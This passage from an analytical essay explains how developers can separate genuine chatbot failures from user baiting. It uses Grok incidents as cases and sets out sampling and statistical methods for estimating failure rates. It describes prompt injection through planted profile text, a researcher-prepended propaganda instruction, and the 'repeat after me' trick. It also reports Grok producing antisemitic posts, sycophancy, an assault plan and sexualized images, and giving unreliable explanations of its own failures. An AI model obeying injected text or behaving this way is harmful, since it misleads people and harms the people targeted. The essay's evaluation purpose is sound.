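The 4% rate shows that the failure is genuine. The chatbot insulted a whole nationality in reply to one in 25 neutral questions about a burglary, without any provocation. With only eight failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, but it isn't zero. The last row doesn't prove that deleting the instruction about tone would fix the problem completely, because when a test of n runs finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is 1.5%. None of these rates is the chatbot's overall failure rate, which the developer can learn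 only by sampling ordinary replies.

The example also shows why it is futile to divide the blame between the users and the developer. Without the provocation, the failure rate drops from 62% to 4%, so the provocation seems to account for 58 points. Without the instruction about tone, it drops from 62% to 9%, so the instruction seems to account for 53. Together that makes 111 points out of 62. The sum is too large because most of the failures needed both causes, and it counts those failures twice. The part that needed both is

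62 − 9 − 4 + 0 = 49

That is the rate with both causes, minus the rate with only the provocation, minus the rate with only the instruction, plus the rate with neither. For 49 of the 62 points, the reply would not have happened if either the provocation or the developer's instruction had been missing.

### Grok on 8 July 2025

xAI ran a real investigation of this kind after Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company blamed an update that went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. The update had brought back a set of outdated instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts.

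The best-known exchange began with an account named Cindy Steinberg. According to Czopek, it was a troll account that had called the children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism", and used the phrase "every damn time", which comes from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question."

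The Steinberg account was plainly a provocation, but whoever ran it may have wanted only to enrage human readers, rather than to bait Grok. The question about a historical figure looks more like an attempt to bait Grok, although it did not mention Hitler.

Musk blamed Grok's response to users, writing on 9 July that "Grok was too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please and be manipulated. Two days later xAI published a more detailed statement, part of which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. The company had run "multiple ablations and experiments" and found three instructions responsible. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response. The third was to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the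 post already contained.

xAI said that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". If that is right, the July posts had the same structure as the invented example. A hateful thread supplied the material and the instructions told Grok to match it.

Musk's explanation and xAI's are compatible. Grok was too compliant because somebody at xAI had, in effect, instructed it to be. Excessive compliance is a defect in the product, so Musk's statement was a poor defense of the company even if it was accurate.

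Critics said the trouble went beyond compliance. Engadget reported that some of the antisemitic replies and Nazi references came without any prompting, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* noted that observers had seen antisemitic comments with no clear context or request. If true, this would mean that Grok failed on ordinary inputs. But an observer who sees only the last question and the reply can easily miss a hateful post further up the thread, and xAI said Grok had been echoing such posts. Some of the other replies had an obvious source. The Decoder cites NBC News reports that Grok responded approvingly to antisemitic memes and Hitler emojis that users had posted.

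The Steinberg exchange gives the critics better evidence. The offensive post, as Czopek describes it, was about dead children and fascism. Grok brought up Jewish surnames based only on the account's name, unless someone else in the thread had hinted at the subject. A developer could test this by replaying the thread with the account renamed Cindy Miller. If Grok then condemned the post without mentioning anyone's ancestry, the surname had triggered the antisemitism. If Grok still brought up Jews, the case against it would be even stronger. xAI has the thread and could have run this test, but it reported no such test in its statement.

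In its statement, xAI identifies the lines it blames but doesn't say how often Grok failed with or without them, or what it did in threads that contained nothing hateful. Figures for those threads would have answered the critics.

The timing partly supports xAI's account. Users had been trying to make Grok say outrageous things long before 7 July, so bait alone can't explain an outbreak that began with an update and ended soon after xAI withdrew it. But the timing can't show which instruction caused the failure. Since the previous weekend, the published system prompt had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and xAI removed that line on 8 July too. Only ablation can separate the effects of instructions that changed at nearly the same time. xAI's list of three instructions leaves out the published line, and outsiders can't verify whether that omission is correct.

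Finding the instruction also doesn't explain where the antisemitism came from. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that the output was unsurprising from a model initially trained on unfiltered internet text, and that xAI's changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to produce it. On this view, Grok picked up the antisemitism in training and the instructions brought it out. Deleting them was sensible, but it didn't change the underlying model, so another instruction or a cleverer provocation might have the same effect.

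### What outsiders can test

People outside the company can't replay a thread on the original system, but they can vary the questions. Foulds, Feldman and Pan (2025) recount in *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized* that for a day in May 2025, Grok spread a debunked conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. Those questions were clearly not bait, so this incident was much easier to judge than the one in July.

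The pattern also suggested a cause. Guzdial, one of the AI researchers who spoke to 404 Media, reasoned that a subtler change to the model's parameters would have affected only relevant questions, so a model that brings up South Africa when asked about baseball was probably instructed to. xAI soon confirmed that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt.

Researchers then recreated the failure. According to State of Digital Publishing, they added an instruction before their own questions that told Grok to treat the claims of genocide as true and to cite a particular chant. Grok then included the propaganda in answers about baseball statistics and how many times the television channel HBO has changed its name.

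Adding a line to a prompt and producing the failure is ablation in reverse. It proves that such a line is enough to cause the failure, but not that the company's prompt contained one. A developer who removes a line from the real prompt and sees the failure disappear has stronger evidence about what happened, but the reverse test is usually the best one available to outsiders.

### November 2025: absurd praise for Musk

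Musk again blamed users in November 2025, when Grok began to praise him extravagantly. Grok told users that Musk was fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Einstein, and that it would have picked him over Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft. On 20 November Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to make a model misbehave.

Neutral questions produced the same praise. When a user asked Grok for the single greatest person in modern history, it named Musk, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. That question doesn't mention Musk or suggest an answer. Asking whether Musk or James is fitter does mention Musk, but it is still an ordinary comparison that a working chatbot would have handled without difficulty. The Daily Beast also found that many of the prompts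 behind the embarrassing answers were open-ended.

Users did bait Grok later. PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best* describes how they noticed that Grok would flatter Musk on almost any subject, and then deliberately asked about obscene ones. Grok declared him the best in the world at drinking urine. Musk's explanation fits these later posts fairly well, but it can't explain the earlier ones that gave users the idea. Anyone who saw only the most widely shared screenshots, which were the crudest, could have concluded that the whole affair was a prank.

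Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* reported an informal test close to the replays a developer would run. Users gave Grok the same claim under two names, and it agreed when the claim was attributed to Musk but disagreed when it was attributed to Bill Gates. Changing only the name is a good test because the wording of the question can't explain the different answers.

The other test compared two versions of Grok. The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports that the private chatbot, when asked to compare Musk with James, said James had a "significantly better physique". If both versions ran on the same model, the fault was in something that only the public account used, such as its instructions or the posts it retrieved. One answer to one question is weak evidence, though. The Verge also read the system prompt that xAI publishes. It found no line that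 clearly explained the praise, and it found an instruction not to base answers on Musk's stated beliefs. The instructions could still be the cause, because xAI said the July failure came from outdated instructions that an update to other code had introduced.

The model itself may still be at fault. Engadget pointed out that the praise started within days of the release of a new version, Grok 4.1. xAI tests its models for sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and publishes the scores in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). Gizmodo noted that the score had risen from 0.07 for the previous model to 0.19 or 0.23 for Grok 4.1, depending on the mode, where lower is better. This increase may not explain the praise, because sycophancy tests usually measure whether a model agrees with the person who is asking, and most of the people asking about Musk were hoping to laugh at him.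 The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* also reports that safety training had greatly improved the model's resistance to adversarial attacks. Three days later Musk blamed an adversarial attack, although the tests in the card concerned other kinds.

xAI deleted many of the posts and did not answer Engadget's questions about them. The cause is still unknown, but the replies to neutral questions are enough to reject Musk's account of it. A developer can establish that a failure is genuine without knowing what caused it.

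### August 2026: claims planted in profiles

In August 2026 users found a way to make Grok post text from their own profiles. They put a baseless accusation that Musk viewed child sexual abuse material and a call for his assassination in their profiles, and Grok published both. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reported the trick, which closely resembles the "repeat after me" command that users had used on Tay ten years earlier.

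The developer could settle most of this case quickly by replaying it with harmless text in the profile, such as a claim that bananas are blue, and checking whether Grok posted that instead. If it did, the accusation would reveal nothing about what Grok tends to say about Musk. The developer could also ask Grok about the accusation from an account with an empty profile. Users came close to doing this when they asked Grok to explain itself, and it called the accusation a system error with no evidence behind it, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the affair.

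The most striking version of the story, in which Musk's own chatbot turned on him, is a manufactured failure. But Grok's account did publish a call to murder a named person. That is a genuine failure, and it matters little that a user wrote the words. A developer who replaced the text, saw that Grok was merely repeating its input, and closed the report would have made a serious mistake.

In 2024 a security researcher warned that Grok's system prompt began with details from the user's profile (name, handle and location), which put words chosen by the user among the developer's instructions. This invites prompt injection, in which a model obeys text that it should only read. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes the researcher's complaint that xAI had closed all the reports as "Informational". It is unclear whether the 2026 trick used the same route.

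Grok's own explanation was prompt injection, and headlines repeated it. That may well be correct, but a chatbot's explanation of its own failure isn't evidence. The model normally has no access to the server logs and generates whatever explanation seems plausible. On 8 July 2025, Grok's replies to users described its antisemitic posts from a few hours earlier as an error "from an earlier model iteration". xAI investigated and blamed the instructions instead.

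### January 2026: requests to undress people

Replay is misleading when the provocation is the request itself. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis, in sexual poses or without clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women.

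The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children. It classified about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualized. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, from which the group estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 such images of children. With a count of 101, sampling error would change that estimate by only about a fifth in either direction.

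The complaint about Grok was that it undressed people in images when a stranger asked, so replaying these threads without the requests is the wrong test. Grok would produce no such images, and a developer following the earlier steps would wrongly blame the users entirely. The useful test here is to keep the requests and change what Grok is permitted to do, which X ended up doing on the live system. In mid-January, it stopped letting people ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests to put people in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website, where the restrictions did not apply, went on making sexual images in private.

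The 14-fold increase is weak evidence that Grok had become worse, because Grok may have granted the same share of a much larger number of requests. Musk helped cause the surge in requests by posting a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) notes that an image-altering feature had also launched in late December, so the two nine-day periods may not be comparable. The crowd greatly increased the harm but did not create the fault, which a single tester with one photograph could have found before launch.

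Some of these replays would be illegal. Producing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, whatever the purpose, so a developer can't rerun the logged requests and count the results. It has to stop the test before an image is generated and check whether the system would have accepted the request.

Musk later warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences", as Masnick (2026) recounts on the blog Techdirt. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that the company was also facing lawsuits that argued xAI was responsible for what Grok made. Oregon and Virginia sued in November, alleging that Musk's companies had deliberately given Grok weak safeguards to attract users. On 1 December New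 Mexico alleged that the companies had ignored years of warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The courts have yet to decide these claims, but they don't have to choose between them, because a user can be guilty of requesting an image and a company can also be at fault for building a system that produced it.

### When provocation excuses an output

If a chatbot also fails without the provocation, the failure is genuine even if users baited it. If it fails only when provoked, the developer has to check its policy, because provocation excuses an output only if the policy allows that output for that kind of request.

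Under this rule, many reported outputs are not failures. The user who asked Grok to translate a condolence message in the voice of Snoop Dogg, with curse words, got what they asked for. A developer whose policy permits swearing on request can close that report, however offensive the cropped screenshot looks. The rule also separates the November posts sensibly, since a developer might well permit flattery of Musk in answer to a silly question about his talent for drinking urine, but can hardly permit it in answer to a plain question about history.

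Provocation does not excuse other outputs. In July 2025 a user asked Grok for a plan to break into the home of Will Stancil, a political commentator, and Grok supplied one that involved sexually assaulting him, as TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk* reported. The user asked for it explicitly, so "Grok was too compliant" would be accurate, but it would not be a defense, because no acceptable policy allows a chatbot to help plan an attack on a named man. The call to assassinate Musk is inexcusable for the same reason.

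The verdict depends heavily on how the developer describes "such a request". Someone who asks for a villain's speech and someone who asks for propaganda may want nearly the same words, and a developer can reach either verdict by calling the request fiction or incitement. The developer has to base the description on the logs, which show what the user wrote and the rest of the thread, rather than on a guess about the user's motives.

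The policy also has to exist before the incident, or the developer can write one afterward that excuses whatever happened. Even then, the rule misses harms that the policy doesn't cover. X said in January that it continued to have "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and child sexual exploitation, so Grok's images of that kind broke a policy that X claimed to have already. But X announced its ban on pictures of real adults in bikinis only after the flood of such images. A developer applying the rule strictly on 2 January might have found that they broke no stated policy and closed the reports. The women who complained were still right, and their reports had exposed a fault in the policy that replays would not have revealed.

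## Measuring how often the failure happens in ordinary use

Replaying a saved input shows how often a chatbot fails on that input, but people send it millions of different ones. A developer has to grade a random sample of replies to estimate the failure rate across all of them. Complaint counts can't provide this rate because they also depend on how many users report failures and whether a campaign adds to the total.

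Drug side effects, like chatbot failures, are hard to measure from user reports. The FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, collects reports of suspected side effects but warns that they can't be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Many cases go unreported, some are reported twice, and publicity affects how many people send reports.

Checking user reports before counting them doesn't help much. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to posts that break its policies. That share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because people who go looking for forbidden content don't report it when they find it. Similarly, a user who asks a chatbot for an abusive reply and gets one has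 no reason to report it.

Viral posts are an even worse guide to how often a failure happens, because people share replies for being outrageous. Ten viral failures could come from a thousand replies or from a billion.

The developer draws a random sample of replies from the server logs, giving each reply the same chance of selection whether or not anyone has reported, shared or deleted it. Mass reporting therefore doesn't affect which replies are selected. Graders then compare each sampled reply with the policy.

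In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well random samples predict failures. They took random ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and graded the results. After the model's release, they compared these forecasts with its behavior in real use. They also made forecasts from prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, which is roughly the evidence a developer has after collecting notorious screenshots. For kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the random sample got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for forecasts from the notorious prompts, which is about what chance would give.

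The random sample predicted the size of the rates less reliably. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, but the worst was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the live one. A developer can avoid these differences by sampling replies the live chatbot has already posted.

### What @GrokSet measured

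Outsiders can't see the logs, so they have to collect public posts from the platform. @GrokSet, a collection by Migliarini and colleagues, contains 182,707 threads from X with about 1.1 million posts, from March to early October 2025. The team ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, which flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%. Three people then read all 366 and found that Grok was rarely toxic unless it was playing a requested persona or copying a hostile user.

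A rate of 0.09% with 366 failures implies about 400,000 replies. Chance alone would move the rate by only about a tenth of its value in either direction, so the other sources of error matter far more.

The period includes Grok's antisemitic outbreak of 8 July 2025, yet the table of flagged replies lists no identity attacks. It lists 150 replies as obscene, 117 as generally toxic, 63 as insults and 36 as sexually explicit. Someone who read only that table would wrongly conclude that Grok had never attacked a group of people.

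The deletions explain part of this, because xAI removed many of the July posts and Migliarini and colleagues could collect only what was still online. They therefore call their rate a conservative lower bound. Deletion can distort a count badly because moderators remove the worst posts first. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, only 29% of the 101 sexualized images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on 15 January 2026. A researcher who started collecting that day would have found about 29 of them and greatly underestimated the rate.

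The sampling schedule also hid the July outbreak. The team collected up to 300 conversations from each six-hour block, however busy Grok was, and cut this to about 150 in July and the first week of August while adjusting the software. At that rate, the 16 hours when the faulty update was live would contribute about 400 conversations, or 0.2% of the collection. Even if Grok had failed in one in 20 of them, that would have added only 20 failures, or fewer if any were deleted.

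The labels may also have hidden some antisemitism. The software gave each flagged reply a single label and tested for insults before identity attacks, so it would have labeled an antisemitic insult as an insult. Hateful statements without swear words, such as "Adolf Hitler, no question," may not have reached the threshold.

### The rate depends on the definition

Detoxify scores text between 0 and 1, and researchers choose how high a score counts as toxic. Migliarini and colleagues used thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the category. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied a threshold of 0.1 to conversations that users had chosen to share and flagged 3.7% of Grok's replies, about 40 times the rate in @GrokSet. The two samples differ in other ways, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

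Yan and colleagues also ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 6.3% of Grok's replies and 3.1% of those from Anthropic's Claude. Detoxify reversed the order, flagging 3.7% of Grok's replies and 6.4% of Claude's. The sample of Claude's replies was small, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust any ranking of chatbots by toxicity that relies on a single tool.

Changes in how human graders label samples can also change the measured rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that the measured rate of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. A developer who rewrites the grading instructions during a scandal therefore has to regrade the older samples to compare the new rate with the old one.

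The versions of Detoxify that Migliarini and colleagues used are also limited by language, covering only English and six other European languages (counting Turkish). Bobek and colleagues found that most prompts to Grok in the spring of 2025 were not in English, and some were in languages those versions don't cover, such as Japanese.

Toxicity is only one kind of failure, and some toxic replies are not failures. If the developer's policy allows swearing on request, many of the 150 obscene replies were acceptable, and removing all of them would lower the rate to about 0.05%. A toxicity filter for text would also have missed Grok's extravagant praise of Musk and the sexualized images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images that Grok had made. The 0.09% is best read as the rate of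 crude language in replies that stayed online. It is still useful because it shows that Grok did not routinely abuse people in those replies, although someone who had seen only screenshots might have assumed it did.

### How large a sample has to be

If a developer finds 9 failures in a random sample of 10,000 replies, the measured rate is 0.09%, but other true rates could easily have produced the same count. A sample would contain 9 or more failures only 2.5% of the time if the expected number were 4.1, and 9 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 17.1. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 4 to 17 failures, or from 0.04% to 0.17%. A sample of 100,000 with 90 failures would narrow this to between 0.07% and 0.11%.

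If a developer changes the system prompt and failures fall from 9 in 10,000 replies to 5 in the next 10,000, the drop could be chance. A drop at least that large would happen about one time in five even if the change had done nothing. Williams and colleagues also found that misbehavior rates typically varied more within a single model's deployment than between models, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted its instructions along the way. Comparing last month's replies with this month's is therefore risky. It is better to run the old and new prompts at the same time, each on a random half of the traffic.

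The limit of 3/n that applies to replays without a failure also applies to a sample of n replies, because the chance of finding none is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

where p is the true failure rate. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. No failures in 3,000 replies still allows a rate of 0.1%, slightly more than the rate in @GrokSet.

These intervals assume that the replies are independent, but replies from the same thread are not, because a hostile user can provoke the same kind of failure several times in one thread. The developer should sample individual replies from across the log rather than sampling whole threads.

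They also assume that the graders are right, and when failures are rare, even a few mistakes matter. Suppose an automated grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Among 10,000 replies with 9 failures, it will flag about 8 real ones and 10 harmless ones, and the measured rate will be double the true rate. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

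Here m is the measured rate, f is the share of harmless replies the grader flags, and s is the share of failures it catches. The correction works only if the developer knows f very accurately, which would require people to check tens of thousands of harmless replies. Having people read the 18 flagged replies is much easier.

### Oversampling risky replies

Graders working through a simple random sample spend most of their effort on harmless replies. The developer can get a better estimate from the same number of replies by sampling the risky ones more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

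Suppose a chatbot posts a million replies in a day and 900 are failures. A cheap filter marks 20,000 replies as risky, and these include 800 of the failures. The developer grades 5,000 of the risky replies and 5,000 of the other 980,000. A risky reply had one chance in 4 of selection, so each failure found there stands for 4. Any other reply had one chance in 196, so each failure found there stands for 196. In general,

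estimated failures = sum of 1/πᵢ over the failures found

where πᵢ is the chance that reply i had of entering the sample.

The developer should find about 200 failures among the risky replies, which represent 800 after weighting, and probably none or one among the rest. The estimate is then 800 if there are none and 996 if there is one, while the true figure is 900. The typical error is about 150 failures, half that of a simple random sample of 10,000 replies. A developer who forgot the weights would find 200 failures in 10,000 replies and report a rate of 2%, which is 22 times too high.

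Dobi and colleagues sample posts at Pinterest according to each post's risk score multiplied by its number of views. For three kinds of violation, these samples contained between 6 and 11.4 times as many violating posts as samples drawn by views alone.

A failure that the filter misses has a weight of 196 instead of 4, so a single one can change the estimate a lot. Leaving out the low-risk replies would make the estimate look steadier, but it would mean assuming, without saying so, that the filter misses nothing. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a 2026 paper on testing models that rarely fail, keeps some ordinary inputs in the sample so that no single weight becomes too large.

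Reports can safely be part of the risk score. If a campaign reports thousands of harmless replies, graders will read more of those replies, but each will count for less, so the estimated rate won't rise. The only harm is a less precise estimate, because graders spend their time on harmless replies. As Dobi and colleagues note, a risk score that drifts tends to widen the interval and doesn't bias the result.

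### Separating ordinary use from baiting

Mass reporting doesn't affect a random sample of replies, but baiting does, because it makes the chatbot produce real failures that the sample can include. To know whether the chatbot has become worse, a developer has to separate changes in the model from changes in what people ask it.

Bobek and colleagues used a language model to sort prompts to Grok by purpose. Requests for information made up 36.6%, requests to check a claim 17.8%, and harassment only 0.4%. Suppose Grok fails on 10% of the harassing prompts and 0.05% of all others (both rates are invented). The overall rate is then

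0.4% × 10% + 99.6% × 0.05% ≈ 0.09%

If a campaign raises the share of harassing prompts to 4%, the overall rate rises to about 0.45%. The chatbot seems five times worse, although it responds to each kind of prompt as before.

The remedy is to report the two rates separately, or to calculate the overall rate using the mix of prompts from a normal month. Epidemiologists adjust for age in the same way when they compare death rates between countries. But bait is hard to recognize. The harassment label is a poor stand-in for it, since a request to write something in the voice of a rapper would probably be labeled as humor. The labels are also rough. When two research assistants sorted a sample of the same prompts by purpose, the program's average balanced accuracy against their labels was 77%.

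### Rates per reply and per view

So far p has been the share of replies that are failures. Social platforms more often report the share of views. Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring how much of the air people breathe is a pollutant. For a chatbot, with Vᵢ as the number of views of reply i and Yᵢ equal to 1 if that reply is a failure and 0 if it isn't, the two rates are

per reply = ΣYᵢ / N

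per view = ΣVᵢYᵢ / ΣVᵢ

Suppose a million replies get 50 views each and 900 of them are failures. The failure rate is 0.09% per reply and 0.09% per view. Then a group of users spreads one of the failures until it has 5 million more views. The rate per reply is still 0.09%, but the rate per view is now about 9.2%, because 5 million of the 55 million views went to a single bad reply.

Amplification can't change the failure rate per reply, which measures the chatbot's behavior. It did change the rate per view, which measures how often readers saw a failure and rose a hundredfold. If the developer publishes only the rate per reply, people who saw the post all week will think the company is hiding something. Publishing only the rate per view will make the model seem much worse than it is, and the developer may retrain it even though it hasn't changed.

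The rate per view is also much harder to estimate. In this example nearly all of it comes from one reply, so a random sample of 10,000 replies would miss that reply 99% of the time and give a figure close to 0.09%. The developer has to include the most-viewed replies deliberately, as Pinterest does by sampling according to views. Organized users can inflate the view count as well. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* notes that one person who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer. Counting distinct accounts partly helps, but a group with many accounts can still inflate the count.

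@GrokSet records the number of views of each post, so researchers could calculate both rates from it. The published 0.09% is per reply.

### Rare and severe failures

For common, mild failures, such as swearing uninvited, a developer can decide in advance what rate is tolerable and act when the estimated rate is clearly above it. One more screenshot doesn't affect that decision. This rule is dangerous for failures such as helping to plan an attack on a named person, because a single case can do irreparable harm. One such case, confirmed in the logs, is enough reason to act, whatever the random sample shows.

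A sample of ordinary size gives almost no information about failures this rare. If 10,000 replies contain none, the true rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 per million. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million graded replies without a failure. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limit, since a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in that simulation is about 10%.

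Testers should look for severe failures on purpose, but finding one doesn't show how probable it is, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates the probability of a failure for a single prompt. Its method alters the model's parameters until the failure becomes common, samples replies from the altered model, and weights each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. The weighting is the same correction as for risky replies, applied to the model instead of the log.

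Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures across many prompts from a small test. A prompt that produces a refusal nearly every time may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They therefore measured the probability q that each test prompt leads to the failure, and converted it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log q)

Among the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of the share that score above a given threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. The researchers fitted that line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

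A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an estimate that rough is far better than the zero an ordinary test would have given. The method depends heavily on those ten scores, and it assumes that real users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

Jones and colleagues considered attackers who don't adapt, but organized users share what works, as Tay's tormentors did with "repeat after me". A prompt that very few users would have tried on their own became common. For severe failures, then, a developer whose chatbot attracts baiting should pay more attention to the probability of failure on the worst known prompt than to the average over ordinary use.

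## Recognizing an organized reaction

A developer who knows how often a chatbot fails still has to interpret sudden bursts of complaints. If 300 people ran into the same bad answer separately, the chatbot is probably giving it to many others, but if they are members of a forum who all followed one link, the chatbot may have given it only once. The developer can look for signs that the people complaining acted together, but most research on those signs covers Reddit, YouTube and Twitter, and very little concerns chatbots.

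### What one false vote can start

On sites that display scores, early votes influence later ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this for five months on a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave each of 101,281 comments one false upvote, one false downvote or neither. A false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. False downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also enough upvotes from people correcting them to offset the effect. According to MIT News, this herding occurred under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under those about economics, IT or general news.

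Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit and got a different result for downvotes. On average, one false downvote lowered a comment's final score by 37% and a post's by 5%. One false upvote raised post scores by 11% but had no reliable effect on comments. A few very popular items distort averages on Reddit, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but downvotes still lowered comment scores when the researchers left out the top 1% of scores.

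The two sites rank comments differently, which may explain the disagreement. Reddit moves low-scoring comments down the page, so fewer people see them and can correct an unfair vote. The site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by time alone.

If likes on a chatbot's replies work the same way, a developer can't undo a campaign by deleting its votes. Suppose a group casts the first ten votes on a reply and 200 strangers follow its lead. The strangers are real users, so their votes remain after the developer removes the ten. Neither experiment involved a chatbot, so this is an extrapolation. The effect shouldn't apply to thumbs ratings if users can't see how other people rated the answer.

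### Raids from other communities

Brigading often starts with a link. In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) studied 137,113 cases in which a post in one Reddit community linked to a post in another, over 40 months and 36,000 communities. To find out whether a link had sent people across, they compared the linked post with an unlinked post from the same community and about the same time, with a similar number of comments. From the 12 hours before the link to the 12 hours after, comments by members of the linking community increased 8.8-fold on the linked posts and 1.6-fold on the comparison posts.

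Kumar and colleagues counted any increase above 1.6-fold as a mobilization, which gave 22,075 cases. This threshold is low, because 1.6-fold is the average for posts without a link, and some of those must exceed it by chance. A program that was 80% accurate sorted the links by tone and classed 1,809 of the mobilizations as hostile. Fewer than 1% of the communities started 74% of these. The people who posted the hostile links were unusually active in their own community, while those who followed the links and commented were less active than comparable members.

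The other 20,266 mobilizations, or 92%, followed a link with a neutral or friendly tone, and moderators did not remove significantly more comments than usual. A developer who treated every burst of Reddit activity from an outside link as hostile would therefore be wrong most of the time.

Raids can also cross from one site to another. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (Hine et al., 2016) examined comments on 19,568 YouTube videos linked in 10,809 threads on /pol/, the 4chan board whose users baited Tay. For 14% of the videos, commenting peaked while the /pol/ thread was still active. That alone doesn't prove a raid, because people may link to a video when it is already popular.

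The researchers therefore measured how closely the two conversations were synchronized. They calculated the delay between every post in a thread and every comment on the video, then found the most common delay. If people were commenting in both places at once, this delay would be close to zero. Videos with delays near zero received more comments containing hateful words and were more likely to share commenters with other videos in the data, which suggests that the same accounts took part in several raids. Hine and colleagues concluded that raids were taking place but did not claim they could classify individual cases.

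A campaign can also be much smaller than its press coverage suggests. In September 2016, /pol/ users launched "Operation Google", which replaced racial slurs with the names of technology companies to get around moderation. Hine and colleagues searched a 1% sample of Twitter for the campaign's hashtags. On its busiest day, the most popular hashtag appeared in five of three million sampled tweets, which suggests about 500 across all of Twitter.

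These findings probably carry over in part to complaints about a chatbot. A link on a hostile forum should produce a burst of replies and reports soon afterward, and the same few forums may well cause most hostile bursts. But YouTube raiders left public comments and could enjoy watching the effect, while reports go into a queue that only the company can see. Outsiders therefore can't check whether reports follow the same pattern.

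### Vote rigging on a chatbot leaderboard

The closest research to chatbot feedback concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site gives each model a score ξ using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = e^(ξA) / (e^(ξA) + e^(ξB))

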